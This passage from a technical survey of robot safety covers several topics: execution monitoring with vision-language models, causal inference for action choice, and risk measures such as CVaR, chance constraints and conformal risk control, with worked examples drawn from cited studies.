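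*Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on simulated aerial images with fog, rain, snow, dust and falling leaves. The researchers trained six object detectors, each for different conditions, and found conflicts between their predictions using the rule that an object belongs to only one class. A program chose which detector to trust for each class, keeping as many predictions as possible while limiting the number of conflicts. Over 15 test sets, its F1 score was on average 13.6% higher than that of the best single detector. Checking for conflicts can't recover details that the weather hides, though, and in the worst weather the program scored only 0.21, compared with 0.18 for the best detector.

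They also can't expose a consistent mistake. *NSDL* (2026) describes a system in which a language model states the facts and a solver writes a plan for several robots. The solver accepted 109 plans that obeyed its rules but could never work because they started from false facts. Of these, 55 took something from a closed cabinet and 24 involved an object that didn't exist.

Actions provide a stronger test because the symbolic model predicts their effects. If the robot executes `grasp(milk)` and `holding(milk)` is still false, the grasp failed or one of the facts it relied on was wrong. This check can reveal changed dynamics as well as bad perception. By contrast, *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026) found that learned policies sometimes continue the original sequence after an action has failed.

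*Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (Oloo, Altaweel and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built from the preconditions and effects in a PDDL model. Before each action, Google's Gemini answers five differently worded questions about each precondition. If the answers conflict or the view is poor, the robot moves its camera. After the action, the robot checks the effects in the same way, and if any check fails, it corrects its model and replans.

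The robot completed 88% of 100 real household trials, compared with 76% and 69% for two other systems. Those systems differed in other ways too, so a simulated test that switched off parts of the monitor is more informative. Grasping and cutting failed half the time by design:

| Checks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Preconditions and effects | 66.5% |
| Effects only | 53.0% |
| Preconditions only | about 41% |

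Questions about specific facts, such as "Is the robot holding the cup?", also worked better than asking whether the action had succeeded.

The weakness of this approach is that it relies on a VLM to judge whether the action worked. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 VLM-based failure detectors on 2,197 manipulation attempts, and the best had a balanced accuracy of 77%. If a detector correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures, and one action in ten fails, only 27% of its alarms are real. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes a monitor that stops the robot permanently at the first violation. If that monitor used this detector, and the detector's errors were independent, it would let a perfectly executed ten-action task finish only 7% of the time. *RESCUE* (2026) argues that researchers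 should test monitors together with the interventions they trigger.

A false alarm can also replace a correct belief with a wrong one. In *WorldSketch* (2026), a robot pushed a toaster-oven door to its stop, but the visual check detected no change. As a result, the robot's belief in its correct theory of how the door opens fell from 74% to 22%. After another push, a VLM compared before-and-after images, and the belief rose to 88%.

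Keeping the check separate from the planner helps. *FEIJOA* (2026) examined 20 failed actions by a Spot robot. With only a status message, the language model in charge treated the failed step as done in 9 cases. Images from before and after the action reduced this to 6, and a separate verifier's verdict reduced it to 2. But the researchers found these failures by checking cases that the verifier had marked as failures, so the test probably leaves out failures that the verifier missed.

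Effect checks can also suggest that a concept is missing from the robot's model. If the milk reaches the shelf as planned but the shelf breaks, the check on(milk, top-shelf) fails although every precondition held. The robot can't invent the predicate cracked(top-shelf) from that failure alone, but an engineer who sees the same unexplained failure several times knows where to look for the missing predicate.

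Some assumptions are easier to check without looking at the scene. Zheng and colleagues suggest that robots should monitor whether their own operating assumptions still hold. A designer could record the camera model, lens settings and software version used for calibration as ordinary facts, and have the robot compare them with its current setup at start-up, so that it would detect a new camera before taking any pictures.

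## What does causal reasoning add to probabilities?

A robot can choose the worse action even when its estimated failure rates are perfectly calibrated. This happens when the conditions that cause failures also influenced past choices of action.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose a robot's logs cover many placements on two shelves, some in good light and some in poor light:

| Light | Upper shelf fails | Lower shelf fails | Share of upper-shelf cases | Share of lower-shelf cases |
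|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 5% | 90% | 20% |
| Poor | 40% | 20% | 10% | 80% |

The upper shelf fails more often in either light. Yet its overall failure rate in the logs is $0.9 \times 10\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 13\%$, while the lower shelf's is $0.2 \times 5\% + 0.8 \times 20\% = 17\%$. The upper shelf looks safer because the robot mostly used it in good light. Light is a confounder because it affected both which shelf the robot chose and whether it failed.

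The 13% answers a question about seeing: of the logged placements on the upper shelf, how many failed? A planner needs to know about doing, or how often placements would fail if the robot chose the upper shelf whatever the light. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation $do(\cdot)$ for this:

$$P(\text{fail} \mid do(\text{upper})) = \sum_{\text{light}} P(\text{fail} \mid \text{upper}, \text{light})\, P(\text{light})$$

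If half of all placements happen in good light, placements on the upper shelf fail 25% of the time and those on the lower shelf fail 12.5% of the time. This calculation is called backdoor adjustment.

Checking calibration on the logs wouldn't reveal the problem, because 13% of the logged upper-shelf placements did fail. A robot that checks the light and has a separate failure rate for each condition doesn't need the $do$ notation, since ordinary conditional probabilities already favour the lower shelf. The danger is greatest when the model leaves out light.

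Zheng and colleagues warn that learned correlations may fail when the environment changes. The 13% figure depends on when the robot happened to use each shelf. The four rates for good and poor light are more likely to hold elsewhere, so engineers can recombine them to match the lighting in a new building. In a basement where the light is poor 90% of the time, the combined rate is 37% for the upper shelf and 18.5% for the lower.

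In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Social Navigation Signals in Corridor Scenarios*, Baldo, Castri and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal with a simulated robot at a busy corridor junction. The robot could flash a light to ask pedestrians to make way. Over 100 crossings, it succeeded 63% of the time with the signal and 84% without. But it signalled only when the passage looked blocked, and sometimes the obstacles were suitcases, which the signal couldn't clear.

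| | No signal | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| No suitcases | 51 of 52 succeeded | 19 of 19 |
| Suitcases | 1 of 10 | 5 of 19 |

Adjusting for the suitcases changed the estimated effect of the signal from −21 percentage points to +6. The first figure is misleading, but the second is weak evidence that the signal helps. If two more of the ten crossings with suitcases and no signal had succeeded, the estimated benefit would have been almost zero. The simulated pedestrians also always obeyed the signal.

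Adjusting for more variables isn't always better. The signal works by reducing crowding, so comparing only crossings that were equally crowded after the signal would remove the effect that Baldo and colleagues wanted to measure.

### Models, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable, which calculates its value from its direct causes and from unobserved influences. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In the shelf example, arrows run from light to the choice of shelf and to failure, and from the choice of shelf to failure. An unobserved influence on failure might be how slippery the carton is.

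An intervention replaces one equation with a fixed value. If an engineer orders the robot to use the lower shelf, light no longer affects the choice, so the arrow from light to shelf choice disappears and the rest of the model stays the same.

A counterfactual question is about how a past case would have turned out if something had been different, such as whether a carton that fell from the upper shelf would have stayed on the lower one. The standard procedure, given in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026), is to update the probabilities of the unobserved influences based on what happened, then make the intervention, then calculate the outcome.

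Suppose the robot picked the upper shelf by tossing a coin, the carton fell, and nobody recorded the light. The fall raises the probability of poor light from 50% to 80%. If the influences other than light are independent between the two shelves, the probability that the carton would have fallen from the lower shelf is 17%. It is 50% if everything that makes a placement fail on the lower shelf would also make it fail on the upper one, and zero if the remaining causes of failure on the two shelves never overlap. All three models fit every failure rate in the table, and more trials can't show which is right, because the robot can never place the same carton on both shelves at once.

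Many robot studies use a causal Bayesian network, which has the same kind of graph but stores conditional probabilities instead of equations. That is enough to predict the effects of interventions, but counterfactuals generally require the equations.

### Action rules are causal claims

The rule for place(milk, top-shelf) describes what will happen if the robot performs the action, so it is a causal claim. *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems* (2011) makes this connection explicit with a program that derives an action's indirect effects from its direct effects and general rules about the domain. For example, if the milk moves to the shelf and can only be in one place, it is no longer in the gripper.

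A causal rule can be wrong even when every fact in the symbolic state is right. The rule may leave out a cause, such as poor light, or a side effect, such as a carton pushing a jar off the back of a shelf. A rule learned from recordings may also include a false cause. If a person always switched on the lamp before opening the fridge, a learning program could make lamp-on a precondition for opening it. The robot can correct this error by trying to open the fridge with the lamp off, but not by learning from more recordings of the same person.

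A program can use these rules to predict what would happen in a different setting. *Cross-Domain Demo-to-Code via Neurosymbolic Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that takes a procedure demonstrated in one setting and simulates it step by step from the symbolic state of another. The system flags each action whose preconditions fail. A VLM then proposes a replacement, and the program checks that the replacement's preconditions hold. If a precondition is missing from the rules, though, the check can't detect when an action violates it.

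*DeepSWIP* does something similar for DeepProbLog programs, treating the logical rules as the equations of a structural causal model. To model the effect of opening a fridge, it deletes the rules that determine is-open(fridge) and adds is-open(fridge) as a fact. Ordinary weighted model counting then computes the resulting probabilities. These are exact for the program as written, but the program may not describe the real fridge accurately.

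### Choosing where to put a block

*COBRA-PPM* (Cannizzaro, Groom et al., 2024) uses a causal Bayesian network to decide where a robot should place the next block on a tower. The program considers 25 positions on top of the tower. For each one, it draws 50 samples of the possible errors in measuring and placing the blocks, and runs them through a physics simulator to estimate the probability that the tower will stand. The robot aims for the middle of the region where this probability is high.

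In 88.6% of 1,000 simulated cases, the program correctly predicted whether a three-block tower would stand. Cannizzaro and colleagues also had a simulated robot add a block to 50 different towers, ten times each. It succeeded in 94.2% of the 500 attempts, compared with 74.4% when it always aimed for the centre of the top block. With placement errors switched off, the success rates were 100% and 70%.

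The result shows that simulating the physics helps, because aiming for the centre ignores whether the lower blocks are off balance. It doesn't show that the $do$ operator helps, because ordinary conditioning would give the same probabilities when the robot's choice depends only on its measurement and the calculation already takes that measurement into account.

The noise model also understated the horizontal placement errors, which matter most for balance. Cannizzaro and colleagues averaged the error over three directions to get 1.57 cm, but the two horizontal errors were 1.79 and 2.77 cm. They demonstrated the method on a real Toyota robot without reporting a success rate.

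### Explaining and preventing failures

When a stack falls over, a useful explanation identifies something the robot could have done differently. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) learned a causal Bayesian network from 20,000 simulated attempts to drop one cube onto another. The network linked success to the dropped cube's horizontal position and the drop height, and correctly left out the cubes' colours.

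After a failure, the method changes one setting at a time, in small steps, until it finds the nearest combination with a predicted success rate above 80%. In one example, the robot dropped a cube from a height of 5 cm and 1.5 cm off centre, with a predicted success rate of 58%. Lowering the drop by one step raised that rate to 91%, so the explanation was "The upper cube was stacked too high". Moving the cube towards the centre would have worked too, so the explanation the person hears depends on the order of the search.

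Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro compared the network's predictions with 180 real stacking trials on each of two robots and found matches of 71% and 69%. If this score is one minus the average gap between predicted and actual success rates, as their description suggests, the predictions were off by about 30 percentage points on average. Real stacks began to fail at lower drop heights than simulated ones, so a stack with a predicted 80% chance of success may succeed much less often on a real table.

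*A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (2022) uses the same search before the drop. If the network predicts a failure, the program moves the cube to the nearest position that should work.

| Simulated task | Failures without correction | Failures with correction | Good attempts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking one cube | 74% | 1.9% | 42% |
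| Stacking three cubes | 81% | 20% | 91% |

The three-cube network predicted failure for 98% of towers, so the program corrected nearly every tower. A simple rule that always centred each cube might have done as well, but the test didn't include one. The simulation also had no robot, so the cubes fell from exactly the corrected positions, without the placement errors a real arm would add.

Using the one-cube network three times in a row did slightly better than using the three-cube network (18% failures) and needed a twentieth of the data. However, only the three-cube network can link the third cube's fall to a bad placement of the first cube that looked successful at the time.

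*Interventional Causal Circuits for Safe Robot Action Testing and Failure Recovery* (Vasantakumaar, Schierenbeck and Beetz, 2026) describes a more recent system that diagnoses plans rejected by a safety test. In the study, a simulated robot carried milk from a kitchen counter to a table. A plan specifies where the robot stands at each end and which arm it uses. When a plan fails the test, the program changes the setting most likely to have caused the failure, instead of drawing a whole new plan at random.

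Over 5,000 runs, this reduced failed attempts from 97 to 87 with a good planner, and from 4,280 to 2,674 with one that Vasantakumaar and colleagues had deliberately made worse. Average recovery time with the worse planner fell from 35.5 to 16.3 seconds.

Calling the method "causal" may overstate what it does. The model learned from 1,742 successful runs and no failures, and the program attributes a failure to the setting whose value is least plausible under that model. This is close to finding what was unusual compared with past successes, but an unusual position can be harmless. The study also compares the method only with random redrawing, not with a non-causal program that steers towards common values.

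### Judging actions that nobody took

Driving logs record what happened after the action the driver chose, but a planner also has to evaluate the actions the driver did not take. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, builds a test for this in the MetaDrive simulator. For each logged situation, the simulator tries the paths and speeds a planner could have chosen and records whether each was safe over the next few moments.

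The proposed NeSyWM adds symbolic risk variables and penalties for breaking rules to a neural world model. A separate safety program uses the model's calibrated scores to block dangerous actions. The main error to avoid is a "false-safe" decision, which means accepting an unsafe action. Models trained only on positive examples could predict very accurately by the usual measure and still make many of these errors. Penalties based on symbolic rules reduced these errors substantially, according to the study's abstract, which gives no rates. A larger training run used 194,470 short stretches of driving.

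A planner choosing its next move needs only the effect of an intervention, since the outcome hasn't happened yet. Crash investigators need a true counterfactual, and Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) show in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* that driving world models often don't provide one. In their example, a red car came out of a side street. They gave a model the video from before the red car appeared and asked for the same scene with the camera car accelerating. The model produced a plausible video without the red car, but in this episode the red car would have come out anyway.

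Zhang and colleagues tested two models, Vista and DrivingWorld, on 186 cases in the CARLA simulator, which can replay the same scene with a different action. A score of 0 corresponds to a video in which the event never happens, and 1 to the true replay. Vista scored 0.38 and DrivingWorld 0.31. When the models also received images from what really happened, moved to the new camera position, their scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67. Images from five frames too early gave scores of only about 0.4, so the gain came from information about the right moment.

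The other vehicles in these tests followed fixed scripts for about a second. Over a longer period, they would react to the changed driving, so the recorded images could be misleading. For example, a pedestrian who would have stopped might keep walking in the predicted video.

### Who draws the graph, and what does it leave out?

Engineers usually write the causal graph by hand, and a missing arrow can change the answer. Baldo and colleagues drew no arrow from the crowd reading before the robot's signal to the reading after it. But when the robot didn't signal, it took the two readings less than a tenth of a second apart, so they must have been almost the same. An algorithm that learned the graph from the data found this arrow, and adding it raised the estimated benefit of the signal from 6 to 11 percentage points.

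Learning the graph reduces this problem but doesn't remove the designer's influence. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro still chose the variables, and in a second task, dropping a ball into containers, they had to set the direction of four arrows themselves. The learned graph also depends on the range of the data. Drop height affected success in their one-cube experiment, but when most drops were lower, the graph had no arrow from height to success. *Learning Causal Structure Distributions for Robust Planning* (2025) keeps a probability distribution over possible graphs instead of choosing one, so a planner can account for uncertainty about the arrows.

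Hidden causes are harder to deal with. If the logs don't include the light, nobody can adjust for it, and the upper shelf still looks safer. One solution is for the robot to choose the shelf for each placement by tossing a coin. Light then can't influence the choice, so the failure rates approach 25% and 12.5% even if nobody has thought of light. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro relied on this when they randomized the cube positions.

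However, a robot that chooses shelves at random would need about 150 placements on each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between them at the usual 5% significance level, and about 56 of the 300 would fail. This is one reason so many of these experiments take place in simulators, where no real jars break, although a simulator contains only the causes that its programmers included.

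Simulators can also replay the same chance events with a different robot action, which no real experiment can do. *WhatIf* (2026) describes a design in which a program copies the simulated scene and tries different actions with the same random seed. This gives the true answer to a counterfactual question, at least for the simulated world. On a real robot, engineers can only test whether the suggested correction works in general. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro did this for several example towers, with three real trials of the original placement and three of the corrected one.

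## How is uncertainty turned into a decision about operational risk?

The grocery robot estimates a 60% chance that the top shelf is clear and a 95% chance that the bottom one is, but the best choice also depends on how bad each outcome would be. Suppose a collision has a penalty of 100, reaching the bottom shelf adds 5 and a second look adds 2, and the look always shows correctly whether the top shelf is clear. The expected penalty is then $0.40 \times 100 = 40$ for using the top shelf straight away and $0.05 \times 100 + 5 = 10$ for using the bottom shelf. If the robot looks first and uses the bottom shelf only when the top one is blocked, the expected penalty is $2 + 0.40 \times 10 = 6$.

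Suppose the robot can also leave the milk for a person to put away, at a cost of 12. The best plan then depends on the cost of a collision, although the robot's belief is the same in every row:

| Cost of a collision | Plan with the lowest expected cost |
|---|---|
| Below about 10.5 | Use the top shelf straight away |
| 10.5 to 140 | Look, and use the bottom shelf if the top one is blocked |
| Above 140 | Look, and leave the milk for a person if the top shelf is blocked |

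A sponge behind the bag would belong in the first row, a jar of jam in the second and a bottle of someone's medicine in the third. The ranges are wide, so the designer doesn't need to assign an exact value to a jar.

### Averages and worst outcomes

A plan with a low expected cost can still risk a rare disaster. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average. Planning for the worst case is no better, because a car that had to rule out every possible crash could never drive.

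Two common measures lie between these extremes. The value at risk (VaR) at 10% is the smallest cost that the robot exceeds in at most 10% of cases. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 10% is the average cost of the worst 10% of cases. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, give a formula for CVaR that planners can minimise directly:

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(X) = \min_z \left( z + \frac{E[\max(X - z,\, 0)]}{\beta} \right)$$

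Here $X$ is the total cost and $\beta$ is the share of worst cases to average, such as 0.10. With the bottom shelf, 5% of cases end in a collision and have a total cost of 105. The other half of the worst 10% have a total cost of 5, so the average over the worst 10% is 55.

| Plan | Chance of collision | Expected cost | VaR at 10% | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top shelf | 40% | 40 | 100 | 100 |
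| Bottom shelf | 5% | 10 | 5 | 55 |
| Look, then bottom shelf if needed | 2% | 6 | 7 | 27 |
| Look, then a person if needed | 0% | 6.8 | 14 | 14 |
| Leave it for a person | 0% | 12 | 12 | 12 |

A robot that minimises expected cost looks first and falls back on the bottom shelf. One that minimises CVaR leaves the milk for a person. One that minimises VaR uses the bottom shelf without looking, because a 5% chance of a collision lies beyond the 10% cut-off and so doesn't affect VaR. Majumdar and Pavone give an extreme example in which the option with a 20% chance of losing ten billion has the lower VaR of the two. They also reject the common practice of adding the variance to the average cost, because it can make a robot choose an option whose cost is never lower than the alternative's and sometimes higher. Banking regulators moved from VaR to CVaR for market risk in 2014.

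CVaR also gives some protection against bad calibration. As Akella and colleagues explain, it belongs to a family of risk measures that equal the highest expected cost over a set of probability distributions. For CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes, the set includes distributions that make an outcome up to ten times as likely as the robot estimates. If the bottom shelf's 5% chance of a collision were really 50%, the expected cost would be 55.

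Measures of tail risk can be inconsistent across the steps of a plan. Majumdar and Pavone describe a plan whose CVaR is too high at the start but acceptable in every situation that can follow. They recommend applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the end, which removes the inconsistency but can be very cautious. For the plan of looking and then using the bottom shelf if needed, the robot would first replace the results of using the bottom shelf with their CVaR of 55. The worst 10% of results from looking are then all cases where the top shelf is blocked, so the plan scores 57. Using the bottom shelf without looking scores 55, so the robot wouldn't look, even though looking lowers the chance of a collision from 5% to 2%.

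### Capping the chance of failure

A chance constraint is a cap on the probability of failure. With a cap of 1% on collisions, the lowest-cost permitted plan in the table is to look first, then leave the milk for a person if the top shelf is blocked. A high penalty for failure doesn't impose such a cap. With a collision cost of 100, a robot that minimises expected cost accepts a 2% chance of a collision because avoiding that risk would raise the total expected cost.

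*Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a planner that lets users set separate caps on the probability of different failures in a plan made of goals and time limits. In one example, a small aircraft carries passengers from Provincetown to Bedford by a scenic route. The passengers accept a 1% chance of missing a goal but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a no-fly zone or a storm. A single cap would treat a late arrival and a flight into a storm as equally bad.

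A planner usually divides the cap among the steps, just as a designer can divide a permitted error rate among facts. The share of step $i$, written $\gamma_i$, then sets a safety margin. If the robot's position error is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the planned path must stay at least this far from an obstacle:

$$\text{margin}_i = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\gamma_i)$$

In a ten-step plan with $\sigma = 0.15$ m, splitting a 1% total risk evenly gives each step 0.1% and a margin of 46 cm. If nine of the steps cross open floor, the robot can easily stay 56 cm away from everything during those steps, which uses only 0.01% each. That leaves 0.91% for the step that passes close to a table, where a 35 cm margin is enough.

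*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) reports a test with a 3% cap, in which an even split left most of the permitted risk unused and an optimised split came very close to 3%. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (Barbosa and Löfberg, 2026) also lets the program choose how the robot corrects its errors along the way, which changes $\sigma$. Choosing $\sigma$ and the shares together is hard because the formula multiplies them, so the program picks from a list of correction rules that engineers prepare in advance.

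Replanning can push a robot's total risk of failure above its cap. If the robot makes a new plan after each of ten steps and allows a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of at least one failure can approach 10%. Each time it replans, the robot has to subtract the risk it has already taken from the cap.

### Bounding the loss instead of the miss rate

These calculations all trust the robot's probabilities. Conformal prediction doesn't need to, but it counts every miss equally. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended it to bound the expected loss. The designer chooses a setting $\lambda$ that makes the robot more cautious as it rises. For example, the robot might use a shelf only if its probability of being clear is at least $\lambda$, and otherwise leave the milk for a person. The method takes the least cautious setting for which

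$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \dots + L_n(\lambda)}{n+1} + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss in labelled example $i$, $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\alpha$ is the permitted average. The second term allows for the new case turning out as badly as possible. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method is ordinary conformal prediction.

If a collision counts as a loss of 100 and the average loss may not exceed 1, a robot calibrated on 999 labelled shelves may cause at most nine collisions on them. If the worst outcome were instead a loss of one million, meeting the same limit would require 999,999 labelled shelves, even if nothing went wrong on any of them.

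The guarantee also requires that extra caution never increases the loss. Damage to jars can satisfy this, but a loss that also counts people's time doesn't, because a more cautious robot takes up more of it. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this requirement, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to $B$. They replace each setting's loss with the worst loss at any more cautious setting, which helps only if the requirement already nearly holds. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with applying the same correction to the average loss curve, which gives a lower estimate at every setting. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) replaces the requirement with stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one example barely changes the resulting loss.

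An average loss of 1 still allows a loss of 100 in one case out of 100. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, June 2026) extends the method to conditional value at risk (CVaR) and other averages that give worse outcomes more weight. When CVaR is the average of the worst 10% of outcomes, each of those losses gets a weight of 10 and the others get zero. The largest possible loss also gets a weight of 10, so the method needs about ten times as many examples. With a maximum loss of 100 and a limit of 1, it needs about 990 instead of 99.

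The test used a simulated car facing an oncoming obstacle. The car's prediction of the obstacle's position was wrong by half a metre in each of two directions. The method measured the prediction errors on 1,000 recorded paths and turned them into a buffer around the obstacle. The older method in the table estimated CVaR by sampling from the faulty prediction model.

| Result over 1,000 runs | Sampling from the model | Conformal |
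|---|---|---|
| Runs that broke the risk limit | 52.9% | 6.0% |
| Runs that avoided the obstacle | 67.5% | 100% |
| Average planning time | 104.9 ms | 49.9 ms |

The comparison gives the conformal method an advantage, because only that method used data showing that the predictions were wrong. A planner that used the same 1,000 paths to measure the half-metre error and subtract it might have done just as well. The 6% of runs that broke the limit are consistent with the guarantee, which holds on average over all the paths an obstacle might take. Eom and Ersal haven't yet tested the method on a real vehicle.

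### TAMPURA: learning the odds of each action

A belief-space planner that assumes a single outcome for each action can't compare a safe route to the goal with a quick one that might break something. Curtis, Matheos and colleagues (2024), in *Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning with Uncertainty and Risk Awareness*, present TAMPURA, which keeps several outcomes. An engineer lists what an action may do and what the odds depend on, but not the odds themselves. A simplified rule for picking something up looks like this:

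```
Action:            pick(object)
Preconditions:     position-known(object), hand-empty
Possible effects:  holding(object), broken(object)
Odds depend on:    is-glass(object)
```

The planner first makes optimistic plans, as if it could choose each outcome. It runs the actions from those plans in a simulator, counts the outcomes, and plans again with a penalty on the unlikely ones. After several rounds, it has estimated the outcome odds for the actions that matter to the goal. It then solves a small decision problem with those odds, carries out the first action, updates its belief and repeats. Because the odds are different for glass, the robot may inspect an object before grasping it.

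The table compares TAMPURA with two planners that learned the same odds but chose a single outcome for each action. The score is 1 for reaching the goal, reduced by 2% for each step taken, and averaged over 20 runs.

| Simulated task | TAMPURA | Assumes the likeliest observation | Picks outcomes, penalising unlikely ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting objects with noisy labels | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
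| Stacking with uncertain positions | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Finding a hidden object | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Hitting a puck with unknown friction | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Moving blocks while losing track of its own position | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

Keeping several possible outcomes made no difference in stacking, where the robot could recover from most mistakes. The gains for the hidden object and the moved blocks are convincing, but the gain for the puck could be due to chance, since its standard errors are about 0.1. The learned probabilities mattered most. When the planner treated all possible outcomes as equally likely, its scores fell to between 0 and 0.34.

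TAMPURA is "risk-aware" in a limited sense. It maximises an average score without limiting the chance of failure or giving extra weight to the worst cases. A breakage lowers that score only because it keeps the robot from its goal.

Curtis and colleagues had a real robot arm put cubes into a bowl while a person's hand moved around the table. The robot picked the cubes in the order with the lowest chance of a collision and sometimes waited for the hand to leave. The researchers report no success rate. In their map of the hand, the probability that a spot is occupied shrinks with time since the camera last detected something there. This is worrying because a hand that stays still behind a box gradually disappears from the map. Planning took 20 to 200 seconds in simulation, which is too long for a robot that has to react to a moving hand.

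### Predicting the chance of staying safe

A robot whose neural network turns images directly into movements may have no symbolic state to calculate risk from. In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025) estimate the risk from recent camera images instead. One of their designs predicts directly from the images whether the robot will be safe a given number of frames later. The other forecasts the future scene in compressed form, then classifies it as safe or unsafe. The researchers tested both designs on a simulated racing car that had to stay on its track, a simulated cart balancing a pole, and a small physical car that had to keep to its lane.

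For the racing car, the best forecasting design had an F1 score of 95% when predicting 60 frames ahead and 79% at 180 frames. It misclassified 18% of unsafe cases as safe at 60 frames and 36% at 180, so a monitor that relied on these yes-or-no predictions would miss over a third of unsafe cases at the longer range.

Recalibration made the probabilities more useful. For a simple network that predicted directly from images, the expected calibration error fell from 0.072 to 0.008 for the racing car at 60 frames, and from 0.280 to 0.075 for the physical car at 90 frames. Some of the original error was inevitable because Mao and colleagues had trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases, which are not equally common in operation.

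Conformal prediction then gave each probability an interval. With a target of 95%, the intervals were correct in 96% to 98.5% of tests. Their average half-width was 9 percentage points for the racing car, 4 for the cart and 6 for the physical car. If the racing car's predicted chance of staying safe is 95%, the interval runs from about 86% to 100%, which is too wide for a monitor to determine whether the car meets a 5% cap on risk. The guarantee also covers only the average of a group of similar predictions.

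### Continue, slow down, look, ask or stop?

Zheng and colleagues give no rule for choosing among the fallbacks they list, but a monitor could use the measures above. It would rule out every action whose chance of serious harm exceeds the cap, then choose the remaining action with the lowest expected loss, counting delay as a loss. If no action met the cap, it would choose the one with the lowest CVaR.

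| Action | When it helps | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | A mistake would be cheap or easy to undo | The harm would be severe or permanent |
| Slow down | The robot needs time, or a lighter impact would do less damage | Something is approaching from behind |
| Look again | Another view could settle the question | The doubt comes from chance, as with a slippery carton |
| Ask | A person knows something the robot can't see | The answer would come too late |
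| Stop | Standing still is harmless | Standing still is itself dangerous |

A robot doesn't always have time for all of these choices. A person may take ten seconds to answer a question, and a robot that moves at 1 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs half a metre to stop. Slowing down is often a good first move because it keeps the other choices open. At half the speed, the same robot stops within 13 cm.

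Stopping can be the worst choice, even though designers often treat it as the safe default. Suppose a delivery robot is halfway across a road. If it carries on, it has a 5% chance of bumping into something on the far kerb, with a loss of 20, so the expected loss is 1. If it waits in the road, there is a 2% chance that a car hits it, with a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss is 20. Similarly, a walking robot falls over if it cuts its motors. Akella and colleagues describe a rescue robot that may get stuck if it follows its planned route, but the victim may suffer if the robot spends time finding another. Designers therefore have to choose a safe state for each stage of a task. For the grocery robot with its arm in the fridge, that could mean backing out slowly and putting the milk on the counter.

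### Who sets the costs?

Majumdar and Pavone suggest stating all costs in money. They imagine a government agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough to cover possible damage before the robot may operate, and define the risk as the size of that deposit. This allows delays and broken jars to be compared, but it doesn't settle whose losses count. The owner benefits from a faster robot, while a bystander bears much of the risk of a collision. Letting users choose the cap, as Ono and colleagues do, has the same weakness, since passengers can accept a risk for themselves but not for the people under their flight path. Majumdar and Pavone also propose learning a risk measure from how people judge risks in a given setting, but someone would still have to decide which people to learn from.

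Even when the costs are agreed, calibration data provide little information about the outcomes that matter most. An accident that costs a million and happens once in 100,000 runs, for example, adds 10 to the expected cost of every run, as much as the entire bottom-shelf plan. Yet 1,000 calibration runs have a 99% chance of containing no such accident, so an estimate based on them would probably leave it out. CVaR has the same problem, because 1,000 examples provide 100 cases for averaging the worst 10% but only one for the worst 0.1%.

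Testing alone can't easily fill this gap. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, engineers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. Mao and colleagues relied largely on simulators because real driving data rarely contain many safety violations, but simulators are incomplete too. Engineers can also reduce the damage a collision would do, even if nobody knows how likely one is, by making an arm move slowly and press lightly near glass.

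## Can the safety of the whole loop from camera to action be verified?

Testing tries some of the situations a robot may meet, while verification aims to cover all of them by calculation. A camera makes this difficult. The number of possible greyscale images of 400 by 600 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 578,000 digits. No program can check them all, and no formula describes which of them a real camera will produce in a given kitchen.

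Researchers get round this by leaving the images out of the calculation. They treat the output of the perception network as the truth plus an error:

$$y_k = g(x_k) + v_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the robot's state at step $k$, $g(x_k)$ is the quantity that the network estimates, such as position, and $v_k$ is the error. Conformal prediction uses labelled calibration runs to find a bound that the error stays below in, say, 95% of runs. A program then computes every state the robot could reach with errors below that bound. If none of these states is dangerous, at least 95% of new runs are safe, provided that they resemble the calibration runs.

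### One step of reachability analysis

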